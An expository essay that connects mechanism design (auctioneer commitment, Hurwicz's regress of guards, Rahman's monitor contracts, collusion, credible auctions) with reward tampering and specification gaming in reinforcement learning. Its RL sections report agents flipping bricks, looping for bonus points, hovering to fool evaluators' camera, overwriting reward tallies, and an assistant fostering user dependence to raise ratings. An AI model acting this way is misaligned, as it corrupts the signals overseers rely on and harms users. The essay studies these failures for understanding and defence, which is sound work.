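# Modeling the reward process or the auctioneer as part of the manipulable environment

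## What an incentive guarantee assumes about the party that applies the rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules, for example for an auction, an election, or the funding of a bridge, so that self-interested people with private information still produce a good outcome. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action, and the agent learns to act in ways that collect more reward. Both fields use incentive guarantees. An economist proves that nobody gains by departing from the intended behavior, while a designer of agents hopes that the behavior with the highest reward is the behavior the designer wanted. Such a guarantee depends on a list of what the participants can do, and that list is usually incomplete. An auctioneer, a court, or a computer that calculates a score has to apply the rules,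 and designers typically model this enforcer as if it always worked correctly.

### A second-price auction

An item for sale is worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Each hands the auctioneer a sealed bid, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays the other bid. If both bid what the item is worth to them, Alice gets it for 5 and gains 5, while Bob gets nothing and pays nothing.

Neither Alice nor Bob can do better by lying about what the item is worth to them. Alice pays 5 whether she bids 6, 10 or 1,000, because Bob's bid sets her price. If she bids less than 5, she loses an item she could have bought at a profit. Bob can win only by bidding more than 10, and then he pays 10 for an item worth 5 to him.

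The argument works for any number of bidders. Let $w$ be a bidder's value and $p$ the highest bid that anyone else makes. Any bid above $p$ wins the item at price $p$, for a gain of $w - p$, and any bid below $p$ gains zero. The most a bidder can gain is therefore the larger of $w - p$ and 0. A bid of exactly $w$ always achieves this, because it wins when $w$ is above $p$ and loses when $w$ is below. When the two are equal, winning and losing both gain zero. The bidder doesn't need to guess what the others will bid. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* contrasts this rule with two simpler ones that fail. If the winner pays nothing, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays their own bid, Alice should bid slightly over 5, which requires knowing what Bob will bid.

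Alice never sees Bob's bid. She sees only the price $p$ that the auctioneer gives her, and the proof works only if $p$ really is the second-highest bid. The auctioneer can falsely tell her that somebody bid 9 and charge her 9, and nothing she has observed would contradict the claim. If she expects this, she loses her reason to bid honestly, because her bid now affects her price. She is more or less back in the auction where winners pay what they bid.

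Economists call this assumption "full commitment." As Akbarpour and Li (2020) describe it in *Credible Auctions*, the auctioneer binds herself to the rules and keeps to them even when, having seen the bids, she would profit by breaking them. They point out that the same theory treats bidders differently. They quote Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 definition, which requires that no one find it profitable to cheat, where cheating means behavior that a person can make look legal by misrepresenting their preferences or possessions. In practice, economists applied this requirement only to bidders, so the theory assumes that Alice and Bob will lie whenever it is profitable but that the auctioneer won't.

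### Games and mechanisms

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that gives how much every combination of actions is worth to them. Players may also have private information, called a type, such as the 10 and the 5 above. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each type the player might have, such as "bid my value" or "bid half my value", and a player's strategy set contains all the strategies the model allows. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, because it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction.

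A mechanism is the set of rules: what each participant may do, and what outcome and payments follow from each combination of choices. It is incentive compatible if following the intended behavior is each participant's best choice. For mechanisms in which people simply report their valuations, Nisan's definition is an inequality. For every player $i$, every true valuation $v_i$, every false one $v_i'$, and every set of reports $v_{-i}$ from the others,

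$$v_i(a) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(a') - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}),$$

where $a$ is the outcome after the true report, $a'$ the outcome after the false one, and $p_i$ the amount that player $i$ pays.

The inequality covers every lie a player could tell, but it doesn't cover anything the auctioneer could do, because she is not a player. The model represents her only as the payment function $p_i$, which gives her no way to overcharge. The inequality also doesn't cover what players could do outside their action sets, such as bribing her or breaking into her office. Nisan notes that game theory ordinarily takes the rules to be public knowledge, but this isn't enough for bidders to detect overcharging, since they may all know that the winner owes the second-highest bid while only the auctioneer knows what that bid was.

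The dependence on an honest enforcer extends well beyond auctions. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a rule that chooses among three or more alternatives without using money, and under which any of them could win, is incentive compatible only if one person dictates the result. The usual way to avoid this is to add payments. In the best-known family of incentive-compatible mechanisms, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, what one person pays depends on what the others reported. Suppose a bridge costs 100, and the government builds it if residents' reported values add up to more than that. The others report 70 in total and one resident reports 40, so her report changes the decision and, under the standard version of the payment rule, she pays the shortfall of 30. An official who records the others' total as 65 can charge her 35 without her being able to tell.

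Theorists rely heavily on the revelation principle, which adds further to the enforcer's job. By this principle, if any mechanism achieves some goal in dominant strategies, then so does one in which people just report their private information. The proof constructs a new mechanism that takes these reports and plays everyone's old strategies for them. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it also gives the enforcer everyone's private information and the task of acting on it faithfully.

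### An agent and its score

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$. Their probabilities, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given states, like a strategy in a game. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

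*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. These rewards are listed in a fixed table that the robot cannot change.

Now suppose that a program on an office computer keeps the tally, and that the robot can reach the computer over the network. A robot that finds thirty cans scores 30, but one that overwrites the tally can score any number the file can hold. The table has no row for overwriting the tally. The reward function that an agent actually faces is typically "a computer program running on a nearby computer" (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

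Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They always place the calculation of reward there, because it defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how its reward is calculated, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. The "must" is best read as a requirement on whoever builds the system, not as a fact about computers.

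Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the condition that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. Most experiments satisfy it because a simulator normally gives the agent no way to tamper with its own reward signal. They expect it to fail in important applications, especially where people supply the feedback, because the agent then shares a world with those people and can influence them. In their example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings might raise them by making the user dependent on addictive games, since a user with predictable wants is easier to satisfy. They also observe that the ordinary model uses reward both to measure how well the agent performs the task and as the signal from which the agent learns. One number can serve both purposes only as long as the signal is secure.

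*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) grades the correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning by strength. Some are the same object under two names, some rest on a theorem that carries solutions from one model to the other, and some are structural analogies, which are alike in form but can break down. The likeness between a crooked auctioneer and a score file the agent can reach is a structural analogy, and it breaks down because the auctioneer has interests and the file does not. An economist models the auctioneer by giving her actions and a utility function, then asks whether honesty is her best choice. A computer scientist models the file by making its contents part of the state, where the agent's actions can alter them, then asks whether the agent has any reason to do so. Human raters fit both descriptions, which is one reason they are hard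 to model.

### Tampering with a reward, and exploiting one left intact

An agent can also collect reward its designer didn't intend to give without altering the file. Everitt and colleagues use the term reward process for everything that produces the agent's reward: the implemented reward function, the sensors and other machinery that supply its inputs, and any channel through which a user updates it. The implemented function computes the reward, and the intended function is the one the designer wants optimized. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as the agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process. This excludes "gaming", where the process runs as built and the agent finds a high-scoring behavior the designer didn't foresee.

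*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case of gaming. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over. In the game Coast Runners, the designers gave extra reward for hitting green blocks along a race course, and a boat circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. In both cases the reward program computed exactly what its designers had written. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making certain sequences of moves. An agent that used this bug to set its own score would instead be tampering, even though every button press was legal.

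The two problems are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better reward function, one that also checks that the red brick is the right way up and sits squarely on the blue one, would stop the flipping, but no improvement to the function protects a file that the agent can overwrite. The auction has both problems too. A pay-your-bid rule gives bidders a reason to understate their values even when the auctioneer is honest. A better rule fixes that, but even the best rule fails if a bidder bribes the auctioneer.

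Authors use these terms differently, so readers have to check what each one means. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering as a kind of specification gaming, although Everitt is one of them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "gaming" for exploiting misspecified objectives, and "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for directly manipulating the reward channel. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term and sorts cases by what the agent exploits. It puts tampering in the same category as rewriting software tests, and exploiting a reward model's blind spots in a different one. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment, and say that their categories overlap.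 This distinction does not match the one between tampering and gaming. For example, a simulated robot in Krakovna and colleagues' collection broke a constraint without tampering with its reward process when it used a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. Human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp. The agent altered no code, but it corrupted the evaluators' view, which was part of what produced the reward. Whether this is tampering depends on how far the reward process extends and which influences count as inappropriate, and both are decisions about the designer's intentions. Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody can therefore identify tampering with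 the reward function in a standard Markov decision process, where an overwritten tally is just another state with a high reward. The modeler first has to say which part of the world is the reward function and how the designer meant it to be treated.

### Three questions about a larger model

Researchers in both fields have revised their models to include the enforcer or the reward process. Because the results take such different forms, it helps to ask the same questions about each.

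A model that includes the auctioneer or the reward process in the manipulable environment needs to specify which manipulations are possible. An auctioneer who can misstate the second bid requires a different model from one who can also sell the item twice. Likewise, an agent that can edit its reward function faces a different problem from an agent that can only cover a sensor.

A theorem that honesty is an auctioneer's best choice applies to an ideal profit-seeker, and real auctioneers may behave better or worse. An experiment in which a trained agent did not tamper with its score file is evidence about that agent in that setting, but it doesn't establish whether tampering would have increased its reward.

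A model's residual assumption is what it still takes as given about enforcement or reward. Suppose that Alice and Bob hire a notary to open the envelopes and read out both bids. The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 9, so Alice again has a reason to bid 10, provided that the notary reads out what is on the paper. The notary's accuracy is the residual assumption here, because nobody has yet given the notary a reason to be accurate.

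## Enforcers as players: Hurwicz's regress of guards and Rahman's contract for a monitor

Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1972 definition of incentive compatibility treated cheating as something to make unprofitable, shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for helping to found mechanism design. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), is about the people who enforce the rules. He took his question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he can't trust the guards either. Plato had thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz asked which of them was right about officials, and he began by changing what counts as a move in the game.

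### Legal strategies and the true game

In Hurwicz's terms, a mechanism consists of a list of strategies and an outcome function, which gives only physical results, such as who wins an election. People's payoffs are how they feel about the winner. A legislature can change the rules but not those payoffs.

Hurwicz then extends the list of strategies to everything a person could feasibly do, legal or illegal. The outcome function must therefore also cover illegal acts, whose consequences depend on what police, courts and clerks actually do. He calls the result the true game. The designer wants people to use only the legal strategies in this game, but they can choose illegal ones too.

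In the auction described earlier, Bob's legal strategies are the sealed bids he can submit, and none of them earns him more than zero when Alice bids 10. In the true game, he can also bribe the auctioneer. Suppose she works for a seller who never sees the bids, and Bob pays her 2 to record Alice's 10 as a 1. He wins an item worth 5 to him at a price of 1, so after the bribe he is 2 better off than with his best legal bid.

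Hurwicz defines enforcement as successful when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strong version of this test requires every illegal strategy to be dominated by some legal one, so that obeying is better whatever other people do. He considers that too demanding, since a person who normally obeys the law may lose by obeying it when everyone else is cheating. A natural weaker test requires only that obeying is better when the others obey.

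Implementation includes more than enforcement. For example, a pension law needs an agency to verify who is entitled to money, collect it and send it out, and much of that work involves no punishment. Hurwicz counts implementation as successful if the equilibrium outcomes of the true game match the outcomes the law was meant to produce.

These definitions let Hurwicz answer a claim he had heard from other economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player gains by deviating alone. He replies that this argument assumes that players consider only legal strategies and that some machinery will produce the outcomes the rules specify. In a Nash equilibrium of the legal game, no player gains by switching to another legal strategy, but a player might still gain from an illegal one. A stronger kind of equilibrium doesn't prevent this. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the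 legal auction, yet Bob still gains by bribing the auctioneer.

### A driver, an inspector and an auditor

If an enforcer can take bribes, someone has to watch the enforcer. Suppose a driver owes a fine of 100 and offers the inspector a bribe to drop it. An auditor catches corrupt inspectors with probability $q$, and an inspector who is caught loses 300. The driver will pay up to 100, and the inspector wants more than his expected loss of $300q$. They can agree on a bribe whenever $300q$ is below 100, so the threat of an audit deters them only if $q$ exceeds one third.

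That calculation holds only if the auditor is honest. An inspector she has caught would pay up to 300 for her silence. If they usually settle on 150, his expected loss from taking the driver's bribe is only $150q$, and the chance of being caught has to exceed two thirds before he refuses. If she usually settles for less than 100, even certain detection won't deter him. In *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra modeled this recursion, which earlier models of bribery had left out. An official bargaining over a bribe has to consider that he may soon be bargaining again, this time as the one paying.

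A second auditor could watch the first, but the first can earn up to 300 by keeping quiet, while the inspector could earn only 100. If the first auditor also loses 300 when caught, only certain detection deters her. With a one-third chance of detection, the penalty has to be 900 to deter her and 2,700 to deter the second auditor. Hurwicz notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

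### Hurwicz's ways out

He nonetheless thought Juvenal too pessimistic, because people obviously do keep many rules, and he offered several explanations.

Some rules need no human guard. Spikes at the unauthorized exit of a parking lot slash the tires of anyone who leaves that way, and a convict without a boat can't leave an island too far from shore to swim. Hurwicz considered such devices perhaps the least important of his answers. They replace the person who applies the rule each day, but somebody still has to install and maintain the spikes, and an attendant who can lower them is in the same position as the inspector.

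Hurwicz put more weight on people he called intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to restrain others. In the true game, an intervenor is a player whose preferences exclude illegal acts and whose strategies include ways of influencing everyone else. He believed that such people exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them.

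Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, uses an example from sport to show that a few intervenors can make a large difference. An athlete gives two blood samples. One agency tests the first, and if the result suggests doping, another agency tests the second. The second agency holds the only evidence left, so it can report whatever suits it and nothing can contradict it. The first agency knows that its own report will be compared with one that has no connection to the truth, so it has no reason to run its test either. Strulovici proves that the same failure occurs with a thousand samples, or with any fixed number of pieces of evidence that investigators use up, as long as they work one after another, don't care about the truth, and don't expect it to be revealed later. Under these conditions, no scheme of rewards produces any informative reports. A mathematical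 proof avoids the problem because any number of people can check it.

If everyone knows that the second agency is honest, an organizer can pay the first for agreeing with it, and both results become reliable. Even an agency with only a small probability $p$ of being honest can discipline the others if the rewards and punishments are on the order of $1/p$. But if the others take an honest investigator for a crook, they learn nothing from his report, and nobody can use it to judge anyone else's. So the appeal to intervenors still assumes something about their reputation as well as their character.

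Hurwicz also argued that a society can manage without intervenors. If corrupt policemen have corrupt supervisors, and the supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove them, which gives the next supervisors a reason to control the police. This ends the regress because voters suffer from bad policing themselves, so nobody needs to pay them to care. But voters do need to know what happened. Strulovici points out that the average citizen depends on officials and journalists to find out whether a corruption charge against a politician is true, and that guilty people can destroy documents and intimidate witnesses. A voter who trusts neither officials nor journalists may reasonably ignore their reports.

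The last arrangement is a circle in which guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards replace an infinite number, and no enforcer is left outside the game. But Hurwicz claims only that the circle works if "watching" produces truthful behavior, which is the point at issue, and he gave no formal analysis of when it would. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle looks open to collusion, since each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him.

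Strulovici therefore studies a more favorable case, an endless chain in which a new person checks each monitor. Each monitor can investigate, at a cost, or not, and can then accuse the previous monitor or close the case. Investigations sometimes miss guilt, and a monitor who finds it can take a bribe from the guilty person to stay silent. Even in this case, honest checking is impossible if rewards have any upper limit.

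The driver's case shows why. To make the auditor expose the inspector, her employer has to offer at least the 300 that the inspector would pay her to keep quiet. That reward tempts her to accuse him without looking, so a false accusation has to carry an expected penalty of at least 300. If a false accuser has a three-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty must be at least 400. Whoever catches her must then receive at least 400, or he will sell her his silence, and his own penalty for a false accusation must be at least 533. After thirteen such steps the reward passes 12,000. At some level the money runs out and honest checking stops. The monitor one level down then has nothing to gain from being honest, and the same follows for each monitor below, back to the first inspector. Strulovici concludes that under these assumptions the answer to Juvenal's question is "no one".

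The result applies to unscrupulous monitors who can always make a deal with their neighbors in the chain. Hurwicz gave an example of selfish officials who prosecuted corruption instead of making a deal. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Some higher judicial officials then set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. A sting has an advantage over ordinary supervision because the person who stages the offense already knows what an honest report would contain.

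### Paying a monitor for the right answer

David Rahman designed a contract that uses this advantage. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) begins with a restaurant owner who hires someone to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only the employee knows whether he has counted. If the owner pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if the bonus is for finding none, he will report that everything matches. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie or to count.

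In Rahman's solution, the owner secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays the employee only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He can therefore be sure of his wage only by counting the money.

Many organizations do something similar. Airport authorities project images of bombs onto the screens of baggage inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the full amount reached the property clerk. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, workers who judge image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is already known.

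The full model has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Friday can work or shirk, and Robinson can monitor or rest. Effort costs each of them 1. If Robinson monitors, he learns what Friday did. If he rests, he sees a signal no more informative than a coin toss. Nobody else can observe either man's effort, and Robinson can report what he likes.

The owner would like Friday to work all the time, but she cannot arrange this exactly. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right report in advance and would never monitor, and Friday would then have no reason to work. So she tells Friday in private to work with some probability $\mu$ and to shirk otherwise. She tells Robinson to monitor with some probability $\sigma$, and doesn't tell him what she told Friday. When Robinson was supposed to monitor, his pay depends on both his report and her instruction to Friday.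 With $\mu = 0.8$ he receives:

| Robinson's report | Owner told Friday to work (80%) | Owner told Friday to shirk (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Friday worked" | 1.25 | 0 |
| "Friday shirked" | 0 | 5 |

The two payments are $1/\mu$ and $1/(1-\mu)$. If Robinson monitors and reports what he sees, his report always matches the instruction, provided that Friday obeyed, and he expects

$$0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2.$$

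If he rests, he keeps leisure worth 1 but has to guess. Always answering "worked" earns him $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ on average, and always answering "shirked" earns $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Either way he expects a total of 2, the same as from monitoring.

At these payments, monitoring is a best choice for Robinson, but so is resting. The owner can break the tie by raising both payments by 10 percent, to 1.375 and 5.5. Monitoring then brings him 2.2, while resting brings 2.1, because the raise increases what he earns from a guess but not the value of his leisure. More generally, multiplying both payments by $k$ gives him $2k$ for monitoring and $1 + k$ for resting, so monitoring is better for any $k$ above 1.

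Friday's pay is simpler. He receives $1/\sigma$ if the owner told him to work, Robinson was monitoring, and Robinson confirms that he worked. If Robinson monitors a tenth of the time, working earns Friday 10 with probability one tenth, which on average just covers the leisure he gives up. A small raise makes working strictly better for him too. He receives nothing when the owner tells him to shirk, since he then gives up no leisure.

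The contract requires no second monitor. The owner loses output when Friday shirks, but his shirking gives her information about Robinson. Rahman remarks that she could avoid this loss by having Friday do something harmless but visible instead, such as changing the color of his socks.

### Which departures need watching

Rahman calls a pattern of behavior virtually enforceable if there are patterns arbitrarily close to it for which some contract makes obedience a best choice. Friday working while Robinson rests is virtually enforceable because the owner can move $\mu$ as close to 1 and $\sigma$ as close to 0 as she likes, although she can never reach either.

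His main theorem applies to any number of agents, each with finitely many choices. A pattern is virtually enforceable, whatever the agents' preferences, exactly when every way of disobeying it is detectable. Disobedience is detectable if, when everyone else is honest and obedient, it changes the probabilities of the reports the owner receives under at least one combination of instructions. The owner may need to give those instructions only rarely.

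The owner can detect different departures with different instructions. If Robinson rests and always answers "worked", the owner catches him when Friday was told to shirk, and if he always answers "shirked", the owner catches him when Friday was told to work. The owner can't catch both lies with a single instruction, but Robinson has to choose his lie before he knows which instruction Friday received. Rahman proves that if the owner can discourage each departure on its own, one contract can discourage them all. This result depends on making pay conditional on the secret instructions, because a contract that used only the reports would have to detect every departure with the same mixture of behavior.

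The theorem requires departures from the pattern that the owner wants to be detectable, but it doesn't require this of departures from monitoring. Suppose the restaurant owner tells her employee to count the notes before the coins, and he counts the coins first. She can't tell, but his total is just as accurate, so she has no reason to care. Rahman's argument generalizes this case. If the owner can't detect a monitor's departure whatever anyone else does, then it produces the same reports as proper monitoring and exposes a shirking worker equally well, so she can let the monitor do that instead. He may then prefer another undetectable departure, but with finitely many options he eventually reaches a behavior from which he doesn't prefer any undetectable departure. The owner therefore only needs to control the monitor's detectable departures, which she does with secret instructions.

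This solves Juvenal's regress only if someone can detect the worker's own disobedience. Rahman gives an example where nobody can. He adds a third option for Friday, playing solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson but is more enjoyable for Friday whenever Robinson is monitoring. If Robinson never monitors, Friday shirks. If Robinson sometimes monitors, Friday does better by playing solitaire than by working, and no payment can reward work over solitaire because Robinson's reports are the same for both. Better incentives for Robinson don't help, because his monitoring can't distinguish the two.

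The worked example and the theorem come from Rahman's September 2010 draft. Rahman makes the same central claims in the abstract of the published version, *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (*American Economic Review*, 2012), including the contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, the case of costly and private observations, and the emphasis on virtual enforcement. There he omits the draft's reference to adverse selection, which means problems caused by hidden information about people rather than by their hidden actions.

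### The size of the payments

Robinson's reward for correctly reporting that Friday shirked is $1/(1-\mu)$, which rises quickly as the owner asks for more work. The reward is 5 if Friday is to work 80 percent of the time and 100 if he is to work 99 percent of the time, and no finite payment is large enough for 100 percent. Under this contract, an owner who can't pay more than 5 for a report has to let Friday shirk at least a fifth of the time. The arithmetic is similar for Strulovici's rarely honest investigator, because the stakes attached to an event that reveals a lie must be large if the event is rare.

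Rahman acknowledges that unlimited payments are unrealistic and treats virtual enforcement as a benchmark. If both rewards and penalties are capped, the owner can reach only some patterns exactly and can no longer get arbitrarily close to the rest. A rule that only forbids fining the agents doesn't change what she can enforce, because she can add a constant to everyone's pay without affecting their incentives, though this costs her more.

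### Collusion between the monitor and the monitored

Friday can defeat the contract by telling Robinson what the owner told him to do. Robinson then collects 1.25 or 5 without looking, an average of 2, and keeps his leisure, for a total of 3 instead of 2. Friday gains too, since he can shirk when he is supposed to work and rely on Robinson to vouch for him.

Rahman replies that Friday could tell Robinson anything, and that not sharing the information is also an equilibrium. With slightly different payments, Friday would have no positive reason to tell Robinson the truth. But Rahman concedes that no payments to these two can prevent Robinson from buying the information. He adds that a second worker would make collusion-proof incentives possible, but otherwise treats collusion as an additional layer outside his model.

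Other economists have made that layer their main subject. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers an employer, a supervisor and a worker, and assumes that the supervisor gets his information for free. If the employer can see every payment among them, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because he gains nothing by lying. Tirole then allows hidden payments. In his example, a production engineer samples the worker's output for faulty pieces, while the employer sees only that the pieces arrived. The employer would like to pay less when the engineer reports more faults, but the engineer can underreport them and split the savings with the worker. No contract can make him report truthfully, and the employer would do better not to hire him.

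Tirole regards this total failure as a special case. An employer who observes something else that depends on quality can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict. As evidence that supervisors side with their subordinates, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where managers found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops. Hidden favors are easier to exchange in long relationships, which Tirole suggests is one reason organizations hire outside consultants and keep independent, mobile corps of civil servants.

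How much damage a bribe does also depends on the evidence. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that in a similar three-level model, the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information, meaning evidence he can't make up. Rahman's Robinson can offer only his word, which makes his case harder. *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bribe that the worker pays before any monitoring takes place, so that the supervisor doesn't monitor and there is no finding to suppress. It shows that the employer can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up.

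An official can also silence a witness with threats. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an authority that relies on an unverifiable complaint and an official who can commit to retaliating against whoever made it. If the authority intervenes only after complaints, the official can infer from an intervention that the witness complained. He threatens severe retaliation if the authority intervenes, and the witness stays quiet. No intervention follows, so the official never has to carry out the threat, which would hurt him too.

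The authority can break this pattern by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. The witness can then plausibly deny having complained, and an official who relies on threats has to carry some of them out, which hurts him too. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustration, corruption raises the official's payoff by 5 and an intervention lowers it by 10. With their other payoffs, the best policy under their formulas is to intervene after half of all complaints and about 5 percent of the time without one. Intervening after only half of complaints keeps the ratio between the two rates low enough to protect the witness without too many interventions against honest officials.

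Chassang and Padró i Miquel contrast their use of randomization with that of Rahman, whose model excludes side deals. Rahman randomizes to make the monitor look, while they randomize to keep the official from knowing what the monitor said. An organization with both problems needs both kinds of secrecy, and a policy designed for one may not help with the other.

### The owner

Under Rahman's contract, Robinson and Friday have incentives to obey, but the owner must keep her word. When Robinson correctly reports that Friday shirked, the owner owes him 5, and she could avoid paying by denying that she told Friday to shirk. She is in the same position as an auctioneer with an incentive to misstate the second bid. Rahman rules this out by assuming that the owner commits to the contract and that her instructions are confidential when she gives them but verifiable afterwards.

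He also explains why she can't hand the job to one of the others. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the firm's profits, which would give him a reason to monitor well. But Robinson would then be paying Friday's wages himself, and once Friday had done the work, Robinson would gain by refusing to confirm it. If Friday were the owner, he would set Robinson's test himself, and he could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instruction.

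Rahman describes two ways to rely less on the owner. One adds a second worker, Saturday, and has the three employees pay one another. Robinson pays the workers whose effort he confirms, and he pays a penalty if his report doesn't match the instructions. Since the payments always add up to zero, the owner has no money at stake and no reason to misreport her instructions. Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. That holds as long as nobody bribes her, and Strulovici notes that Rahman's method is vulnerable to corruption between the owner and the worker.

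The other way does not use secret instructions. Friday decides at random whether to work and registers his choice before acting on it. Robinson's pay depends on whether his report matches the entry. Friday will choose at random only if he is exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so a small change in how tiring he finds the work can make the scheme fail. With secret instructions, the owner can give him a strict incentive to obey. The scheme without them also needs a verifiable record of Friday's choice, which Rahman assumes is reliable.

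## The auctioneer as a player who cheats only when no bidder can tell

Rahman's contract works only if the owner keeps her promises. Akbarpour and Li don't assume that their auctioneer will keep hers. She wants as much revenue as possible, and she breaks the rules of her own auction to get it whenever no bidder can detect it. She cheats by misrepresenting each bidder's preferences to the others, while Hurwicz's definition covered people who misrepresent their own. Akbarpour and Li ask which auctions she would still run honestly.

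### What a bidder observes

The auctioneer announces the rules and then talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. She picks a bidder, sends a message such as "Will you pay 6?", and gets a reply. She makes as many calls as she likes, then ends the auction by choosing a winner and the payments. The rules specify whom she should call, what she should ask and how she should choose the outcome, but she can break any of them.

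If all the bidders shouted their bids at the same moment, the auctioneer could not cheat undetected, because everyone could check the result. Real auctions are rarely so open. Akbarpour and Li note that many bidders at the large auction houses use secret signals, telephones or the internet, and that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made.

A bidder observes his own exchange of messages with the auctioneer, whether he gets the object, and what he pays. His observation has an innocent explanation if the other bidders could have had values that would lead an honest auctioneer to produce exactly the same observation. A deviation is safe if every bidder's observation always has an innocent explanation. In symbols, let $S_0$ be the auctioneer's honest strategy, $\hat S_0$ the deviation, $S_N$ the bidders' strategies, and $o_i$ what bidder $i$ observes. The deviation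 is safe if, for every bidder $i$ and every list of true values $\theta_N$, there are some invented values $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the other bidders such that

$$o_i(\hat S_0, S_N, \theta_N) = o_i(S_0, S_N, (\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i})).$$

The invented values can differ from one bidder to the next, so the auctioneer can tell Alice and Bob incompatible stories. An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives her more expected revenue than following the rules.

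The auctioneer can also deviate before the auction ends. In one of Akbarpour and Li's examples, an agent passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10 percent commission. The agent can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, and neither side can tell, because each sees only what an honest agent could have shown them.

### Three auctions under the same test

In the second-price auction between Alice, who bids 10, and Bob, who bids 5, falsely charging Alice 9 is a safe deviation. Alice sees what she would have seen under honest play if Bob had bid 9, and Bob loses and pays nothing, as he would anyway. The auctioneer earns 4 more than under the rules, so the second-price auction is not credible. The auctioneer could also charge Alice 10 by pretending that Bob bid 10 and lost the tie, but not 11, because no bid by Bob would make Alice win at that price. Akbarpour and Li quote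 an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mailed-in bid on every lot.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so Alice bids less than her value. Suppose she bids 5 and Bob bids 2.5. If Alice wins, the auctioneer has to charge her exactly 5, because Alice knows what she bid. The auctioneer could safely tell Alice that somebody outbid her, and then sell to Bob for 2.5 or keep the object, but the auctioneer would earn less either way. The first-price auction is therefore credible. Akbarpour and Li prove that in any credible auction with a single round of sealed bids, what the winner pays depends only on the winner's own bid. If it also depended on the other bids, the auctioneer would always lie about them to make the payment as high as possible.

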